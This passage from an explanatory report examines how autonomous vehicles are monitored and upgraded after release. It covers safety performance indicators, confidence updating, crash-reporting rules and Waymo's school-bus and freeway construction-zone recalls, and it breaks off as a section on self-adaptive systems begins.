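To measure this, they use the stopping distance formula from the checker example, 0.5v + v²/10. Each time a car passes a parked van, it logs its speed and its distance from the point where someone could step out. A car travelling at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) needs 9.4 m to stop, so if that point is only 8 m away, the pass counts as a breach. The SPI is the number of breaches per million km, and the threshold is three.

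The engineers can measure breaches more accurately than the car could at the time. As the car draws level with the van, its sensors get a better view of the gap, and the engineers can use those later readings to correct the car's earlier estimate of the distance.

This is a leading indicator, so it can give a warning before any harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, such as collisions with pedestrians. In the earlier example, a pedestrian was about to step out from behind one van in 1,250. At six breaches per million km, twice the threshold, a breach would coincide with a pedestrian stepping out only about once every 208 million km. Counting breaches could reveal the problem after one million km.

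According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. But a leading indicator is useful only if it is connected to harm. For example, a car whose camera gets worse at detecting pedestrians will brake for fewer of them, so the number of emergency stops will fall as the car becomes more dangerous. The standard therefore highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with what lagging indicators later show, and recalibrating the leading ones. This takes a long time for serious injuries because they are rare.

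The company also has to justify its threshold. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 considers a product safe if its remaining risk is acceptable according to its own safety case, which leaves the company to decide what is acceptable. A reviewer should therefore ask how the company chose three breaches. At one pedestrian per 1,250 breaches, that threshold allows one dangerous encounter in about 417 million km, or roughly 1 per cent of the earlier limit of one harmful event per four million km. That seems a reasonable share for one hazard among many, whereas a threshold of thirty breaches would take up a tenth of the limit.

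### Updating a claim with field counts

Suppose the engineers expected two breaches per million km at release but weren't sure. They can describe this belief with a gamma distribution, which is often used for uncertain rates. Its shape (here 2) and weight (here one million km) work roughly like the number of breaches already seen and the distance driven. The mean is the shape divided by the weight.

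To update the distribution, the engineers just add new breaches to the shape and new distance to the weight. If the fleet has six breaches in its next million km, the shape becomes 8 and the weight becomes 2, so the mean rises from 2 to 4 breaches per million km.

The engineers also want to know how confident they can be that the rate is at most three. For a whole-number shape this is

P(rate ≤ 3) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) mⁱ / i!

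where m is three times the weight, and i runs from zero to one less than the shape. At release m is 3 and the sum has two terms, which gives a confidence of about 80 per cent. After the six breaches m is 6 and the sum has eight terms, and the confidence falls to about 26 per cent.

| Breaches in the next million km | New mean per million km | Confidence that the rate is at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% |
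| 2 | 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 6 | 4 | 26% |

Three breaches in a million km are within the threshold, but the engineers expected two, so their confidence falls. If there are six, twice the threshold, there is still a one-in-four chance that the true rate is acceptable and the fleet was unlucky. UL 4600 still requires the engineers to respond, and waiting for certainty would be a mistake because each further million km may add another six breaches.

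The result also depends on how much the engineers claimed to know beforehand. If they had started with the same mean but a weight of ten million km, they would have been 98 per cent confident at release and would still be 91 per cent confident after six breaches. A company that exaggerates its earlier evidence makes its safety case harder for field data to overturn, so reviewers should check the weight as closely as the mean.

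Troubitsyna and colleagues also say that before releasing a system, a company should ask whether its expected level of safety is acceptable and whether the uncertainty is so large that the true level may well be unacceptable. The expected rate of two breaches per million km met the target at release, but there was already a 20 per cent chance that the true rate did not meet it.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

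Changing one number in a safety case can affect many other claims. The stopping claim assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If the fleet's logs showed that cars could brake at only 4 m/s² in rain, the highest safe speed with a gap of 8 m would fall from 6.8 to about 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). Some passes that the engineers had counted as safe would then be breaches, even though the cars were driving as before.

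With a conventional safety case, someone has to notice when operational data affects a claim and revise the document. A dynamic safety case links claims to that data so that software can recalculate confidence in the claims or flag those that need review. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015 as a way to keep a safety case valid throughout a system's life.

In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) developed tools that store the safety case as a machine-readable model and link its claims to the designs, hazard analyses and mathematical proofs that support them. When an engineer changes a design, the software identifies the affected claims. The researchers applied the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle and built a prototype that evaluates a safety case using operational data.

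The Dagstuhl participants wanted this kind of automation because companies release software faster than people can review a whole safety case by hand. But Troubitsyna and colleagues report that some researchers treat the safety case as a model to calculate with, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate. Calculation suits the braking example, but it can't show whether the engineers have left out a hazard.

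In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Benjamin Herd, Clarissa Heinemann and colleagues want the safety case to respond faster to unfavourable evidence than ordinary Bayesian updating allows. They use subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They split a drive into windows of ten camera frames and add each window's good and bad frames to the evidence about a claim. If a window contains bad frames, they then move a share of the belief in the claim directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in that window.

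Suppose a claim rests on 95 good frames and three bad ones, so belief is 0.95. The next window has nine good frames and one bad one, which gives it a disbelief of 1/12. Adding these frames to the evidence lowers belief only to 0.945. If the penalty then moves one-twelfth of that belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.87. It then takes 19 windows with no bad frames to bring belief back to 0.95, compared with one if the frames were counted without the penalty.

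Herd and Heinemann's team tested the method in the simulator CARLA on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The team counted a frame as bad if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. When the detector missed several cones in one scene, where some cones probably hid others, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Belief rose gradually on a stretch without bad frames. A short night drive provided too few frames to remove the uncertainty. The experiment shows that the calculation behaves as intended, but not that its warnings would come early enough to prevent accidents.

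The team deliberately departs from exact Bayesian updating, and the resulting number is no longer an ordinary probability. In the gamma calculation, six breaches have the same effect whether they come close together or far apart, but in this method the grouping matters. One bad frame removes about 8 per cent of the belief if the window has ten frames, but only 1 per cent if it has 100.

A constant low rate of bad frames also makes belief fall over time, even if the detector hasn't become any worse. As evidence accumulates, each clean window restores less belief, while a bad frame lowers it as much as before. By the same arithmetic, if one frame in 100 is bad, belief falls to about 0.11 after 10,000 frames. Gradually discounting old evidence would stop this decline. Herd and Heinemann's team suggests such discounting, but for indicators that lack fresh data. The method makes sense as an alarm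 that prompts people to investigate, but a belief of 0.11 doesn't mean there is an 11 per cent chance that the detector is good enough.

### Where monitoring goes wrong

To interpret a count of breaches, engineers need to know the distance over which they occurred. If the six breaches had occurred over three million km instead of one million, the engineers' confidence would have risen from 80 to 91 per cent instead of falling to 26. Engineers should also record how many parked vans the cars pass. A fleet that moves from suburbs to crowded city streets passes more vans per kilometre, so it may have more breaches even if its cars pass each van just as carefully.

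Missed events are harder to correct. The simulator gave Herd and Heinemann's team the position of every cone, but a car on a real road can't count the cones it has missed. Engineers can find some missed cones later, because a cone detected at 10 m was presumably also there when the car was 40 m away. They can also have people label samples of recorded video. But if the logs recorded only two of the six breaches near parked vans, the engineers' confidence would rise to 85 per cent, even though the cars had broken the stopping rule twice as often as allowed.

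A car can also detect an event but record it wrongly. The Cruise robotaxi classified its collision with the pedestrian as a side impact, so a monitor that relied on this classification would have miscategorized the event. If the safety case contains no claim about a hazard, it also has no safety performance indicator (SPI) for that hazard. UL 4600 partly addresses this by having engineers use other data to improve their SPIs.

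Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves, using what they call meta-SPIs. One detects losses that occur without a warning from any lower-level SPI. Another detects when an SPI attached to a high-level claim fails but none of those below it do. Both help find gaps in the monitoring, but the first does so only after harm has occurred. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated their proposals in practice.

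Indicators that tend to fail together provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that new software has a braking defect, and that each of two indicators is three times as likely to fail if the defect exists. If both fail and they are independent, the chance of a defect rises to 50 per cent. If they always fail together, perhaps because late detection causes late braking, it rises only to 25 per cent. Passing results can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because two indicators that rely on the same camera can both pass while the camera is missing people.

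Good monitoring can also produce more reports than a company can investigate. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day covers 200,000 km daily. If the company tracks 50 indicators and each records two events per million km, engineers receive 20 reports a day. If one engineer needs two working days to find the cause of each report, the company needs 40 engineers, and ten times as many for a fleet ten times the size. Many reports will share a cause, but engineers first have to work out which ones do.

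Ratiu and colleagues would treat new SPI violations as a warning if they arrive before engineers have finished analysing the earlier ones. The company should then take immediate precautions, such as slower driving or a smaller service area. This is sensible because the more obvious response to a backlog is to raise the thresholds until the reports stop, which is justified only if the engineers can show that the excluded events were harmless.

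Companies also have reasons not to look hard for defects, since an engineer who finds a serious one may delay a release or cause a recall. The Dagstuhl participants called for a safety culture that avoids blame and improves reporting. Automatic logging helps too, because nobody has to decide whether to report a breach, but people still choose the thresholds. A fall in reports can mean that the cars have improved or that fewer people are willing to raise problems. Companies that monitor their cars closely will find more defects, so a regulator that compares companies by their number of reports would penalise the most careful ones.

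### What companies must report by law

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes from 16 June 2025 until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash because its software switched off just before the impact.

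The company must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or sent to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. It must report most other crashes by the 15th of the following month. Since 2025, it no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its car, the damage is $1,000 or less and nothing more serious happens.

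The deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The company's car counts as involved in a crash between other vehicles if it allegedly contributed, even without touching them. Late or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

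NHTSA describes the crashes covered by the order as a primary source of information about potential defects. But the order has large gaps as a monitoring system. It doesn't require companies to report distances, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. It also leaves out near misses and most of the events that leading indicators would measure. For example, it doesn't cover long stops, such as the 1,593 in San Francisco on the day of the power cut, unless they involve a crash. NHTSA can still ask about such events and open an investigation.

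Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its ODD. Outsiders would need this information to check a safety case. The public data have also had errors. NHTSA says companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending and modifying its collection of these reports, and Consumer Reports (2026) was among those that responded.

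A new United Nations regulation on driverless systems gives monitoring a larger role. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers will need audited safety management for the whole life of the system and must monitor and report its performance on the road (UN News, 2026).

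The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests (GlobalAutoRegs). This is close to what Koopman asked for, but in October 2026 the regulation was not yet in force and its drafters were still working out how to apply it. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation after the UN notifies them. The San Francisco power cut had shown the need for a plan to recover from failures affecting a whole fleet, and on 2 October the European Commission proposed amendments that would require one (GlobalAutoRegs).

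Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish its findings. Companies that withhold safety information or give false information commit an offence. The act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. This could reduce the incentive to hide problems. But in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully only in the second half of 2027.

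The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Driverless cars fall outside these monitoring duties because the act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules.

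## How does a field finding become a safe upgrade?

An upgrade is any change a company makes to a system's software, maps, hardware or permitted operating conditions after release. When monitoring shows that cars pass parked vans too fast, engineers have to find the cause, choose a change and show that it hasn't made the cars worse somewhere else. The last step usually takes the most evidence, and companies have the least time for it because the faulty version is still on the road.

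### From a report to a release

The first step is triage, or judging how urgent a finding is. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million km a week and breaks the stopping rule beside vans six times per million km, or 12 times a week. If a pedestrian is about to step out in one of every 1,250 breaches, about 0.08 dangerous encounters would be expected during an eight-week repair, so the next ordinary release is probably soon enough. If the cars instead failed to brake for one pedestrian per million km, there would be 16 such failures in eight weeks, and the company should act the same day.

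The fastest action is usually to restrict where, when or how fast the cars drive, because this can be done before anyone knows the cause of the problem. But a restriction can also shift risk elsewhere. For example, cars that can't use a freeway take city streets, where they meet more pedestrians.

Engineers then look for the root cause by replaying the recorded events and changing one thing at a time. If the breaches stop when the planner receives the van's true position, the error is in perception. If they stop only when the engineers restore last month's planner, the current planner is the likely source. Engineers should also check where else the same cause could act, since a car that misjudges the gap behind a van may also misjudge the gap behind a skip or a hedge.

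What the engineers change determines how much they have to retest.

| Change | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Mark a street as closed | Trips through that street, and the detours |
| Rule in the code | Lower the speed beside vans | Every situation where the rule applies, and any software that uses its result |
| Training data and network | Add pictures of half-hidden pedestrians and retrain | Potentially every output of the network |
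| Operating conditions | Suspend service in fog | The mix of conditions the cars meet |

Regression tests check that the new version still handles what the old one handled. Engineers also need to test many variations of the event that prompted the upgrade, with different speeds, lighting and vans, because software tuned to a single recording may pass on that recording and fail in similar situations. About 3,000 varied trials without a failure would support a claim that the new version fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials.

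The safety case needs revising too. Some of its claims rest on tests of the old software, and at least one may rest on an assumption that the field finding disproved. A good revision often adds a safety performance indicator so that the same problem would be detected sooner if it recurred.

Most companies then release the new version to a few cars before the rest. If 5 per cent of the fleet runs it for a week, those cars drive 100,000 km. A fault that occurs every 50,000 km has an 86 per cent chance of appearing in that distance, but one that occurs every 2.4 million km has only a 4 per cent chance. A staged release is therefore good at catching frequent faults, but with rare ones it mostly limits how many cars have them at first.

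Checking that the repair worked takes longer still. If the old fault caused an incident every 2 million km, the fleet must drive about 6 million km without one, which takes three weeks, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen at all. Showing that it has fallen to a tenth of the old rate takes 60 million km, or 30 weeks.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles published in December 2024, describes this process as a continuing cycle. Under it, makers should plan before release how they will observe an AI component in the field, assess whether what they observe creates an unreasonable risk, and renew the assurance argument when they change the component. Each dataset also has its own requirements, checks and maintenance, so engineers who add 5,000 pictures of half-hidden pedestrians should be able to state what gap the pictures fill and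 how they verified the labels. The specification doesn't set how many regression tests to run or how long to wait before calling a repair successful. The company makes those decisions and has to defend them in its safety case.

### Every version is a new system

Strictly speaking, a changed system is a different system, so the old version's record can't establish with certainty how safe the new one is. If the fleet drives 2 million km a week and gets a new version every four weeks, each version covers 8 million km before it is replaced. Showing by driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a version has at most one collision per 3.85 million km takes about 11.5 million km without a collision. A version exactly at that limit would have a 12.5 per cent chance of driving 8 million km without a collision, so driving alone never gives the company 95 per cent confidence in any version it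 operates.

A release every six weeks would allow enough driving, but known faults would stay on the road longer. A larger fleet gathers distance faster but also exposes more people to a bad version. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation described below. At that pace, four weeks would be just enough for the collision limit. A claim about deaths takes 275 million miles, so the company would have to freeze its software for more than two and a half years to support one.

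So engineers have to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies to the new one. The conservative Bayesian calculation from the section on testing shows how strong that argument must be. Suppose the argument justifies some confidence, before the new version has driven at all, that its collision rate is a tenth of the limit.

| Confidence before driving | After 8 million km without a collision |
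|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% |

Four weeks of clean driving are therefore enough if the engineers can start at about 75 per cent. If they start lower, they would have to wait longer or test more before release.

A map correction on one street is easy to justify because everyone can see what it leaves unchanged. For larger changes, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives. Where both give the same commands, the old version's safety record still applies. If they differ on 0.1 per cent of a 40-million-km archive, engineers have 40,000 km to examine, which is manageable because software can do most of the work. But once the new version would have acted differently, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have responded, so engineers need a simulator from that point on.

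Reusing evidence from before an upgrade is much harder to justify when the cars also get a new sensor or move to a new city, because that evidence came from different inputs or different streets. It is also hard to justify when engineers retrain a network, because they can't identify which part the change didn't affect.

### When retraining breaks what used to work

A neural network uses the same set of learned numbers to produce all its outputs, so adjusting them to recognise half-hidden pedestrians can unintentionally change how it classifies a picture of a cyclist. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip.

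Suppose both versions of a detector run on the same 10,000 pictures of pedestrians. The old version misses 200 and the new one misses 150, so recall rises from 98 to 98.5 per cent. The number of misses changes as follows:

new misses = old misses − repaired cases + negative flips

The improvement of 50 could mean 50 repairs and no flips, or 130 repairs and 80 flips. In the second case, more than half of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make, and an engineer who looked only at recall wouldn't see this. Where the flips occur also matters. The new version is more dangerous, despite its better score, if the 130 repaired cases are people far down the street and some of the 80 flips are children near the bumper.

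When researchers replace a classifier of everyday photographs with a more accurate one, typically a few per cent of the test pictures flip from right to wrong. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point also causes flips. The effect carries over to cars, though the percentages don't, because those classifiers make many more errors than a pedestrian detector should. Any company can measure its own rate by comparing two versions' results on each picture.

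Engineers can reduce flips by rewarding the new network for agreeing with the old one where the old one was right. They can also use an ensemble, which makes the result depend less on any one training run. Neither method removes flips entirely. Forcing the new network to agree with the old one everywhere would remove them all, but it would also preserve every mistake the upgrade was supposed to fix.

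### A fault that arrived with an upgrade

Conventional code can break old behaviour in the same way. In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

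| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software; most of the fleet has it by mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a repair outside the normal release schedule |
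| 5–17 November | The repair reaches all affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, for 3,067 systems |

Neither part was obviously wrong, since better prediction and staying out of a bus's way are both desirable. It would have seemed reasonable to reuse the old evidence about school buses on the grounds that only the prediction had changed. The fault is also easy to miss in a test, because the car does stop and would have passed any test that ended at that point.

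Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, which is one citation per 1.5 million miles. The true rate was higher, since an event could lead to a citation only if somebody recorded it. But even if a fault produced one visible incident per 1.5 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 4.5 million miles in term time to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it. A simulator could have run thousands of bus stops in a night, but that would have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to check how long the car stayed still.

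Waymo, to its credit, detected the first event through field monitoring, but the repair took 56 days to reach the whole fleet, which drove about 16 million miles in that time. The recall report lists no restriction on driving in the meantime, although school buses run at known hours. On 20 November the Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop operating there during those hours, which KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) gives as 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The district says Waymo refused. Its letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), describes one incident in which the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The head of defect investigations at NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had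 stopped operating during those hours or would do so.

Suspending service for eight hours a day would have been expensive, and the company had by then updated its cars. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. That was a strong claim to make in early December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin recorded its 20th citation by 1 December. At the old rate, the fleet would have received about 2.7 citations in the two weeks after the update. Even if the update had changed nothing, there was a one-in-four chance of seeing no more than one. Waymo may have had better evidence from simulation or its own logs, but the public record couldn't yet show an improvement.

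### The same outcome by another route

Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 incidents. The two figures may not measure the same things, but the gap suggests that cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

One such reason came to light on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus on a four-lane Austin street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out.

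Five human drivers also passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human driving isn't absurd. But the incident shows that a repair can miss other causes of failure. Waymo had corrected a calculation about blocking the bus, and nothing in the preliminary account suggests that this calculation was at fault here. The car stopped, and then a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. A regression test of the software alone would have passed, so a safety case for the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

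The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. A company that releases software every few weeks will have replaced the version under investigation many times by then.

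On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

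A majority of incidents after the repair does not by itself show that the repair failed, because the later period was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the faulty version's wide release and the end of the repair, and about 19 between then and the end of March. Suppose the cars met school buses equally often every week, and all the later incidents happened by the end of March. The weekly rate would then have fallen if the later incidents made up less than 68 per cent of the total. The fleet's growth would raise that threshold, and so would closer attention from schools and journalists, because people report more incidents when they are looking for them.

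NHTSA could settle this with the counts, but it marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing. A query is a set of questions and doesn't establish that the repair failed, though it may lead to a new or wider recall. But a repair should lower the rate by much more than a third, and NHTSA has good reason to ask questions when incidents continue for months after a company says it has corrected a fault.

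### Restriction and repair on the freeway

Waymo reacted much faster when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and entered planned roadworks. NHTSA's recall file shows that the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. It lifted the restriction after improving the cars' information about closures and how they respond to them.

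On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

The first set of measures probably helped most with closures announced in advance, and less when a car had to infer from a row of cones that the lane was closed. The interim remedy for flooded roads had the same limitation.

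The second restriction lasted 37 days. Waymo recalled 3,871 systems and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it reduces harm even when the software isn't sure. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

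The construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022, while the school-bus recall covers only versions from 20 August to early November 2025. A company can often remove a fault that arrived with a recent release by restoring the previous version, though this also removes the newer release's improvements. Restoring an older version would not have fixed the construction-zone fault, because no earlier version handled those zones properly.

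The repair did not end the problem. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, and on 19 November it filed another recall because, in unusual circumstances, a car might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

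The restrictions worked while they lasted, since a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. The effect of the June repair is less clear. It may have prevented most such events and left a few unusual ones, or it may have made little difference. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly. Either way, the company had to rely on a restriction again less than five months after freeway driving resumed.

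In a collision that led to the other recall of 19 November, a Waymo car was following directions from an officer at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. The published accounts don't link this fault to the one with school buses, and the causes may be unrelated. But in both cases a car moved too early, so an engineer who had just fixed one fault would have had reason to test every situation in which a car must wait for someone's signal to go.

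### Who approves an upgrade?

None of Waymo's releases needed federal approval. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards through investigations and recalls. California could impose its ban because it issues its own permits for driverless cars. Two other regimes require a check before release.

UN Regulation 156 applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries that approve types of vehicle before sale. An authority audits the maker's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must record which software every approved vehicle runs. Before each update, it must assess whether the update could affect anything the authority has approved. If so, the maker goes back to the authority, which may have to extend the approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version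 or to a safe state.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

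For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. It might promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no decline for any age group. The main advantage of this scheme is that the maker can't lower the threshold after seeing the result, as it could if it wrote a new test plan for each release.

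The plan only covers changes that someone foresaw. Adding a kangaroo category to a detector, or using the stroke software for tumours, requires a new application if nobody planned for it. Regulation 156 works better for unexpected changes because makers don't have to list future changes in advance. Its weakness is that it relies on the maker's own assessment of what an update affects.

The August release shows how each approach might have worked on a robotaxi. Under Regulation 156, Waymo would have had to decide whether a change in predicting other road users could affect approved behaviour. The authority would have looked at the release only if Waymo said yes, but Waymo would then have had to say the same about almost every release, and the authority would have needed to review a large and complex system every few weeks. Under an FDA-style change control plan, the agreed tests would have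 caught the fault only if they included a car that has to remain stopped for a bus. The FDA's approach still seems better for routine retraining, because reviewers review the tests once and can keep adding to them, so each field incident could become a permanent test that later versions must pass.

### What an upgrade can't repair

Some faults require new hardware. In the low-sun example, both cameras lose sight of the pedestrian, so the car also needs a radar, which a software update can't add. Software can still make the car drive within the limits of its existing hardware. If fog cuts the range at which the sensors reliably detect people from 15 m to 12 m, the stopping formula used earlier gives a safe speed of 31 km/h instead of 36 km/h. Slowing down makes the car safe again, but at some point it becomes too slow to be useful.

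Hardware also ages. Lenses get scratched, mountings shift, and lasers lose power. For a surface larger than the laser spot, the strength of a lidar echo falls with the square of the distance, so a lidar whose laser has lost 20 per cent of its power has about 11 per cent less range. A safety case based on tests of new sensors therefore becomes less accurate as the fleet ages, even if nobody modifies the cars. Engineers can monitor the decline by comparing the distances at which each car first detects the same kinds of object, and replace a sensor before its performance falls below what the safety case assumes.

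An upgrade can make an older machine less safe. Suppose a new, larger network takes 0.3 seconds per decision on an older computer, up from 0.1 seconds with the previous network. A car moving at 36 km/h then travels another 2 m before it reacts. Companies therefore have to test each release on the oldest hardware that will run it, or keep separate versions for different hardware generations, which again divides the field evidence between versions.

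Waymo owned all the cars in these recalls, so it could update every one without asking an owner. Some privately owned machines will miss an update because they are out of coverage or switched off, or because the owner postpones it. If 90 per cent of a million cars install a repair within a month, 100,000 will still have a fault that the maker knows about. The maker could disable automated driving until the owner installs the repair, which is reasonable for a serious fault as long as the car can still be driven by hand. A delivery robot or a driverless van can't be driven by hand, so disabling its automated driving would take it out of service.

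Support can also end entirely, for example if a company goes out of business or decides that an old model is no longer profitable. The machine still works at first, but roads, rules and other road users continue to change, and nobody reads the field reports or revises the safety case. A maker could reduce the problem by stating from the start how long it will provide updates, and by setting aside money and documentation for another company to take over. If no company does, the safe course is to narrow the conditions in which the machine may operate as the assumptions in its safety case become outdated, and finally to switch the automation off. The sales contract should include these terms, because owners who paid for a driverless car will not like losing that function.

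## Could the system adapt itself instead of waiting for engineers?

An underwater vehicle on a survey can't wait for an upgrade, because it usually has no contact with its operators until the mission ends. If a sensor fails during the mission, the vehicle has to cope by itself or stop. Engineers can reach a robotaxi every day, yet Waymo still needed 56 days to get its school-bus repair to the whole fleet. A machine that made some changes itself could respond sooner.

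Researchers disagree about how much freedom a system should have to change itself. Many who study self-adaptive systems want the machine to update its models and verify its own changes. Koopman and the current road-safety standards leave people in charge of nearly every change that could endanger life. A middle position lets the machine switch among options that engineers have verified in advance.

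### Learning what nobody could know before release

A self-adaptive system changes its own settings or structure when conditions change. The best argument for building one is that some facts can't be known until the machine is in use. For example, nobody can measure before a mission how fast a sensor will work after it degrades in the third hour. Engineers could design for the worst case, but the vehicle would then move slowly on every mission, including the many in which nothing fails. A machine that never adapts may also be unsafe, because it keeps acting on a model that may no longer be accurate.

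In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) conclude that a system needs new evidence of its safety for as long as it operates. They define "perpetual assurances" as a continuous process in which people and the system together produce evidence that the system meets its requirements. They set ten conditions for this process, including that it must update the safety argument before the system does anything the previous version didn't cover, and that people must be able to audit the result. The onboard software that checks changes also needs evidence that it works. These conditions are demanding, and the paper describes a research programme more than a finished method.

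Most self-adaptive systems use a control loop with four steps. The software monitors the machine and its surroundings, analyses whether the machine still meets its requirements, plans a change if it doesn't, and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, including models that the monitoring step keeps up to date. The loop works above the ordinary control software. It might set a target speed of 3 m/s and leave a simpler controller to maintain it.

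### One adaptation under water

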